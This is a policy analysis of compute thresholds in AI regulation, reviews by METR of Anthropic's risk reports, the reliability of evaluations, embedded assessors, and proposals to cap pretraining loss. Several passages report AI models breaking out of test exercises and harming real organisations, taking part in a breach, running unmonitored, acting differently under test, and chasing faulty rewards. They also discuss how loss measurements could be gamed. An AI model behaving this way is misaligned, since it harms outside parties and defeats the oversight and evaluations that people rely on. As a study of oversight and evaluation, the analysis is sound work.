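A single yearly rate may also fail to reflect differences between large and small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more as training compute grows. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25. A rate measured on the largest models could therefore overstate how much a smaller developer gains.

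Meanwhile, more developers can afford to cross any fixed line. About 20 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These forecasts rest on outside estimates of compute, so if the estimates for other companies' models are as much too high as those for Claude, the true numbers will be lower.

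A fixed line can therefore cover hundreds of ordinary models and still miss a few exceptional ones.

### Ways round the count

Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to its recorded compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this. It was written before the European Commission published its guidelines and California passed SB 53, and those rules closed some of the gaps.

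Compute thresholds now mostly cover fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could train a model to just below the line and then improve it with fine-tuning that Biden's order might not count. They found that fine-tuning raises general performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and proposed counting it above 15%. The EU and California count all of it.

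The 2% figure may also be out of date, since Kaplan says models learn to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning. The remaining gap is that California appears to count compute separately when a different company does the fine-tuning.

**Reusing another model** can save much more compute. Besides distillation, methods include kickstarting, which uses an existing model to guide a new one early in training, and reincarnation, which starts a new run from the results of an old one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, so a model that would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might need 5 × 10^24.

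The EU counts the compute behind an earlier model if the developer starts from its weights, but not if the developer only trains a new model on its outputs (distillation). New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording, which doesn't cover them. To make the state laws match, lawmakers thus dropped a safeguard against one of the most effective ways to reduce training compute.

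**Expansion** means training a small model and then enlarging it, for instance by adding layers. One version, sparse upcycling, copies parts of an ordinary model to make the separate experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%, so a model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might need between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25. The EU adds the small model's compute to the total, so a developer can't avoid the line by splitting one large run into two small ones. But the model still stays below the line if expansion reduces the combined total enough.

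Using more compute for inference, when the finished model answers, reduces the need for training compute the most. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

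This is expensive for a company with millions of users, but much less so for someone who needs a few answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the first of these trade-offs raises the price to between $1 and $10. A group that wanted 300 answers about a weapon would pay at most $3,000.

*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. AISI had already published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest compute limits understate models' skill at cyber tasks. An evaluation with a low compute limit can therefore miss the same capability that a count of training compute misses.

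| Route | Possible saving in training compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Small for general ability | Counted | Counted if the same company does it |
| Distillation | Up to about 10 times | Training the larger model is not counted | No provision for the larger model |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% | Both stages counted | Probably counted if the same company does both |
| More inference | 100 times or more | Not counted, except for private synthetic data | Not counted |

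Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the count for these savings. For example, a regulator would multiply a distilled model's compute by up to ten before comparing it with the line. This would catch more models but complicate the count. The size of each saving is uncertain, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A developer could dispute a multiplier much more easily than a count of operations.

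### Anthropic's proposal to start at 10^25

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

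The spending test covers a laboratory that trains powerful models but has hardly begun to sell them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested a similar trigger, annual spending on AI research or compute, and argued that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the company instead of the model. Spending is harder to reduce by clever training, because a company that distils its models still pays for the larger model, the researchers and the failed experiments.

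Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, protect their models against theft and hire an independent evaluator. An agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic expects the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

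The duties go well beyond SB 53's, though the list of reportable incidents stays close to the California law's. A developer would have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, but would still have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The Hugging Face breach might therefore have gone unreported under these rules too.

Congress has been considering other combinations of compute and company size. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill from July published by Rep. Trahan's office, sets the line for a frontier model at 10^26. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, used the same line and added a revenue test. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a frontier developer would need revenue above $50 million, and a large one above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes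 Federal* notes that the state laws have no revenue minimum for ordinary frontier developers.

Four invented companies show how the tests differ:

| Developer | SB 53 | House draft | Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in AI revenue, largest model 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Presumed covered |
| No revenue, $1.5 billion in AI research, largest model 3 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Presumed covered |
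| $40 million in revenue, $300 million in AI research, largest model 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed covered |
| $20 million in revenue, distilled model at 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only if its capabilities are high enough or the Commission designates it |

Anthropic's framework works best for large companies with efficient models, the case that Anthropic's own disclosure later revealed. It does worse than SB 53 on the third company, which trained a very large model but is too small for the framework to cover. A small company is no safer than a large one if its model has the same capabilities, and it may have fewer people working on safety.

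### The dispute over the draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of [the framework's] ideas into legislative language" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the compute line. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

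Whether Sacks is right depends on whether the bill kept the framework's tests of company size. Cimino's description suggests it did, although Cimino also said the draft omitted some of what Anthropic wanted. 24/7 Wall St. mentions the 10^25 line but no size test. Under those tests, a start-up would have no duties until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research, and very few companies in Silicon Valley do either.

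Without them, the objection is strong. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price keeps falling. Regular outside evaluations could take up a large share of such a company's budget.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the line is about 100 times below leading models, which use roughly 10^27 FLOP, and that fixed compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small rivals. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the first point. If some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, they were less than ten times above Anthropic's proposed line. A threshold of 10^27 would probably have excluded nearly all the Claude models released that year.

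Fixed costs are still a good reason to want a size test. Sacks's argument and Anthropic's framework are closer on this point than one would expect from the public quarrel.

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Cimino later said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

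If the bill overrides state law and includes the size tests, the third company in the table would lose the basic duties it has in California and gain no federal ones. A lower compute line can thus reduce coverage for some developers.

Hashim also criticises the bill for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. With state laws gone, Congress would have to pass any stronger rules itself. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's own advice to review the rules every year.

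### A definition that moves

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that lawmakers should stop relying on a fixed threshold. It found no strong technical basis for the current ones. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, consult companies about it and update it regularly.

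The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and to keep the number of covered models small, but these aims can conflict. The second aim leads to the same gap as the EU's relative definition, which can exclude a model once others overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous.

By contrast, an early version of California's SB 1047 covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the clause was meant to handle algorithmic improvements. Because the clause depended on performance, it would also have covered distilled and expanded models. Lawmakers dropped it before passing the bill.

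Such a clause covers more models every year. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, a developer in December 2026 could match that 2024 performance with about 10^25 FLOP. If it improves by a factor of 6, about 10^24 would be enough. The early bill tried to limit the burden by letting developers claim an exemption for a model they determined could not cause massive harm, but they would have had to explain their reasoning to a new state office. Small developers would have had to assess many harmless models, and a developer that misjudged a dangerous model could have released it.

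A regulator could avoid some of this by screening models by compute first and then evaluating their capabilities. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a promising complement. It also recommends tiered requirements, regular reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose. That clause would be useful because an agency cannot sensibly update a threshold without knowing whether it should follow the leading models or a fixed level of danger.

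### Setting the level of a gate

A gate has to be set low because a model below it escapes every later duty. Suppose a full evaluation costs $2 million, and that evaluating a dangerous model gives a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion. The evaluation is worth its cost if the chance that the model would otherwise cause the catastrophe is above 0.4%:

$2 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 0.4%

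The compute threshold should therefore be set where a catastrophe is still very unlikely, far below the level at which models are probably dangerous.

The gate also needs a margin for progress between reviews. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold must still catch it just before the next review, when developers need less. The margin grows if they can also distil:

threshold = compute needed today ÷ (g^years between reviews × saving from reuse)

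| Time between reviews | g = 2.5, no reuse | g = 6, no reuse | g = 6, tenfold saving from reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |

With yearly reviews and no reuse, a threshold of 10^25 is low enough at either rate, with some margin, but after three years without a review it is too high at both. The last figure in the table is below the 10^23 above which the EU treats a model as general-purpose, so a threshold at that level would cover a huge number of harmless models. Frequent reviews therefore do more good than a very low starting point. Distillation needs a separate rule, such as covering any model that learned from one above the threshold.

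Anthropic's size test makes a low compute line practical, but it also exempts smaller companies, however capable their models are. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would have none of the proposed duties.

A floor can be set much higher than a gate because the detailed rule still applies to everyone below it, just as the risk-weighted rule applies to banks that the leverage ratio doesn't bind. An AI law could similarly require every developer to evaluate its models, and require strong protection against theft for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of the evaluation results. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would still have to be evaluated, but strong protection would no longer be guaranteed. The drawback is that developers of small models would also have to pay for evaluations,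 an expense they avoid under a gate.

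## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report and the reliability of evaluations

A compute threshold that triggers evaluations is useful only if those evaluations are reliable. Banks that set their own risk weights tended to understate their risk, and AI developers also supply most of the evidence about their own models. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if it had existed.

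### Anthropic's argument

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance while working inside the company. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February.

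Anthropic argues first that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much harm without someone noticing. It then argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects everything a model does. The evidence for this comes from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how the company trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour.

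The last part of the argument concerns safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic thinks they would probably prevent a catastrophe if it already knew about the misalignment, or if the misalignment appeared only in some situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to contain hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does.

Anthropic acknowledges several limitations in its case, including that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models grow. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed embarrassing facts, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

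### What METR saw and concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview its staff.

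Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

Even this limited access changed METR's assessment. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

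METR's best guess was still that the risk was low. But it attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reason for the low rating matters because capabilities are growing quickly. A rough formula makes this clearer:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model is misaligned × chance it could cause a catastrophe if it tried × chance the safeguards fail

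If these are 10%, 1% and 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 40% chance of being capable enough, the chance of catastrophe rises to 2%, or 40 times higher. If good training had reduced the chance of misalignment to 0.1%, the more capable model would pose a risk of only 0.02%. Similarly, a bank's loans may perform well because it chose its borrowers carefully or because the economy is booming.

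METR also doubted the tests' sensitivity, meaning how often they detect a problem that is there. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned and the tests always pass a safe model. If they catch 95% of the dangerous ones, a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If they catch only 20%, that chance is still about 8%, compared with 10% before testing, so a pass gives the developer very little information.

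In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but suspected that more misbehaviour of the kind Anthropic had found remained undetected. METR's main disagreement with the company was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the October review point by point. It already concedes part of METR's case in the limitations listed in its own report. The company also gave METR much more access, which it announced five days before the review came out. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

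### Tests that miss things

An evaluation can miss a capability if testers give the model too little time, too few tools or too little computing power, as AISI found with its cyber tests. It can also miss behaviour that appears only occasionally. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

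At that rate, about 21%, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had a 31% chance of never seeing the behaviour. If it had occurred in one run in 1,000, the tester would have had a 96% chance of missing it even with 43 runs. Banks have the same difficulty with their safest loans, because those loans rarely default.

A check can cover a huge number of cases and still miss something, as happened when Anthropic searched its test logs after the Hugging Face breach. The search found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting files for METR found that set and, in it, a fourth incident from January.

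The first search had missed one of the four incidents now known. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The result is reassuring, but the company still depended on the first scan to pick the right transcripts and on its own model to judge them. A bank can make a similar mistake if it leaves a group of bad loans out of the data it uses to estimate defaults, but that mistake is more likely to be discovered because the borrowers eventually stop paying.

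### Selective reporting

Developers can also choose tests that are likely to go well, or report the results in a flattering way. The best recent example concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

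Anthropic chose its wording because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version had reason to care how close the figure was, and they could not tell. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

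METR had found a plainer mistake in the February report: Anthropic had surveyed staff about whether its model could automate research, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR (2026) also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

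Both the wording and the miscount made the risk look smaller, as banks' errors also tended to do. But two examples from one company are weaker evidence of a pattern than the German loan data, which covered many banks.

Models may also behave differently during tests, much as some banks shrank their balance sheets on the days regulators measured them.

### No record of defaults

Loan defaults eventually expose a bad risk model. If a bank reports a default probability of 0.5% and 1% of its borrowers default year after year, its estimate is too low, however the bank justified it.

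There is no such record of AI catastrophes, and nobody wants one. Suppose a model has the same unknown chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of use. After n model-years without a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that:

yearly chance of catastrophe < about 3 ÷ n

Showing that the chance is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 model-years of observation. With 30 frontier models in use at any time, that would take a century, and by then the early models would be weak evidence about the later ones.

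Lesser incidents can partly fill the gap. If evaluators predict that a model will almost never leave a test environment and it does so repeatedly, their prediction was wrong. The 481 million transcripts are probably Anthropic's closest equivalent to a bank's loan records. Outsiders can search them only with the company's permission, whereas the German central bank held its own records of individual loans, which researchers could study without asking the banks.

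It is also unclear how incidents relate to catastrophes. A bank's small and large losses both come from borrowers who fail to repay, but a model that recklessly breaks into a website during a test may or may not be more likely to deceive its developer about something important.

### A model above the line that is wrongly judged safe

If a model like Model A from the first section, whose evaluators missed a dangerous capability, were trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be well above both the EU's and California's thresholds. Both laws would apply, but beyond a few fixed duties, the developer would choose safeguards to suit the low risk it had found. It would have the same duties if the model were only just above the thresholds, so the extra compute would not lead to any further safeguards to make up for the evaluators' mistake.

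A lower threshold would not help this model either, though it could help others. Imagine four dangerous models, two above 10^26 FLOP and two between 10^25 and 10^26, and tests that catch half the dangerous models they examine:

| Threshold | Share of dangerous models the tests catch | Caught | Examined but missed | Never examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Half | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10^25 | Half | 2 | 2 | 0 |
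| 10^26 | All | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering the compute threshold can catch a model that was previously exempt from evaluation, but only better tests help with a model already above the threshold. A lower threshold might even make the tests worse if the same few evaluators had to examine many more models.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors now address some of these errors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators in the company and compared them with the supervisors who work inside large banks. The first six, from METR, have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

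Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, which have less access and more limited publication rights than METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions.

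OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Tests of a finished model leave a lot out. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of the same model for deception and sabotage, dated 9 July. The attack on Hugging Face, in which the model took part, began the same day. However good those assessments were, they could not establish whether OpenAI's sandbox would hold. Assessors inside the company have a better chance of noticing a weak sandbox.

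Outside reviewers can also test safeguards directly. In March, a METR staff member reported several new weaknesses after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI. These tests don't require default records, because an attack on a monitoring system either succeeds or fails.

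METR has also assessed four developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Bank regulators do something similar when they ask several banks to assess the same portfolio, though METR compares companies whose models and methods differ.

| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | The company's control over publication |
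|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report and extensive other private data | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR's report on four developers | Internal models and private information | Each company approved what METR disclosed about it |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever is within the agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

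METR's greater access to private data has not led to more public evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the lightweight October review, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more private data, reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

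That is a reasonable concern, since publishing better training methods would help every competitor build more capable models. But it could justify hiding almost anything about the pace of a company's research. METR could at least say that Anthropic had redacted material and describe how much its findings depended on it. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement where they would most want to check it.

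### Independence and authority

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

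People also move between the two organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. Someone who has worked on Anthropic's safety knows where to look for problems, but may find it harder to criticise former colleagues. Benton (2026) does criticise the industry in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

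METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge of bias. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's February conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and it sharply criticised the August report while Anthropic still had a veto. But six people can examine only part of what a company of Anthropic's size does, though staffing may improve, since METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

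Deep access carries a security risk, because each outside team that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors can use their legal powers without a bank's consent, yet Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors still failed to make it fix problems they had found. METR has no such powers, so if it concluded that one of Anthropic's internal models was too dangerous to use, it could publish a warning but not order the company to stop using the model.

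## Proposals to cap pretraining loss as a fixed limit on scale

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that would apply even to a model that had passed its evaluations. AI companies would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor their models better. No other AI proposal comes as close to a real floor. Twelve days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

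### What pretraining loss measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and later improve it with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss describes the model after the first stage only. In a formula like the one in AI Engineer's *pretraining and midtraining*, it is an average over N tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

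If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, its loss on them is (0.22 + 0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 3, or 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.3, which is the same as if the model had spread its probability equally over 2.3 tokens. Researchers measure the loss, also called log-perplexity, on text that was not used in training, and a lower loss is better.

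More training compute reduces the loss in a fairly predictable way. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a team that published a forecast of 2.252 before a run of 10^23 FLOP and then did slightly better. A common approximation is:

loss ≈ E + k ÷ (a × C)^b

C is the compute used in pretraining, a is the efficiency of the training methods, and E is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. The constants k and b come from smaller training runs. With invented constants (E = 0.5 and b = 0.15), a model might reach a loss of 0.90 with 10^25 FLOP, 0.78 with 10^26 and 0.70 with 10^27. If methods then become six times as efficient, a developer can reach 0.78 with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

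Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit accounts for improvements in pretraining methods. This is a large advantage now that developers can train frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that figure in any one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's article.

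### What crossing a limit would require

In September, Pachocki had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). The November post added a way to measure progress and gave OpenAI's figures, which laboratories normally keep secret. On a set of OpenAI's internal code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model had reached 0.73.

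Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, a released model would reach 0.70 in spring 2027, about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra. The estimate is rough because it is based on a few models and, as OpenAI admits, a small amount of test data.

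OpenAI has proposed "common limits" on training, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would wait at each limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They could then train up to the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

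The proposal resembles a floor because a good evaluation of one model would not lift the limit, so a mistaken evaluation could not lift it. But someone would still have to judge whether the milestone had been reached, and that judgement could be wrong. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or who would decide, and the limits would be voluntary.

Losses per token also can't be compared directly between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second appears much closer to the limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. The adjustment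 probably is easy, since an assessor could use the same text for every company and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

### Gains that loss does not show

Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared loss with its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Anthropic's version also includes results from its internal benchmarks.

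| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different scales, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models had almost the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points more than the first.

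The figures support Kaplan's point, as do OpenAI's data over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Loss has been a better guide in 2026, as Anthropic's loss has fallen while its scores have risen, but it is still an imprecise one. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

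Pachocki conceded in the post that loss does not account for advances outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That model could then most likely help build smarter ones despite the limit.

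### Making a model look worse

A developer under a loss limit would want to make its model look worse at predicting text than it is. Kaplan's second objection is that this would be easy and cost almost nothing, because customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. A developer could, for example, change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or train the model partly for a different objective. Either change would make the loss look worse, but the model could be just as good after reinforcement learning. By contrast, lowering a score for the finished model would mean selling a worse product or lying about it.

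Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give some of the actual text a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable.

A less obvious trick would be to train a model to put 5% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step. This multiplies every other probability by 0.95, which adds −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of 0.73, the level OpenAI has already reached. The developer could restore the real predictions at any time by blocking the token.

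An auditor who could read the training code would probably notice that. Auditors could also train the model a little further to see whether its loss falls suspiciously fast. Larsen and colleagues suggest both checks but warn that some changes would be hard to classify, because a developer may have good reasons to change the model's tokens or training objective. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. A loss limit needs auditors with deep access to a company's training, while a bank's leverage ratio mostly uses accounts the bank must produce anyway.

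### Whether a cap would make training riskier

The third objection resembles the complaint that a binding leverage ratio pushes banks towards riskier assets. Kaplan expects developers who reach the limit to apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into that stage, where it would not count towards the limit.

Reinforcement learning has its own dangers. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with rules for rewarding the model. If one set of rules is faulty, intensive training can teach the model to chase the reward instead of doing what its developer wanted. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment failures to faulty environments.

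As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. Their misbehaviour scores (lower is better), from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

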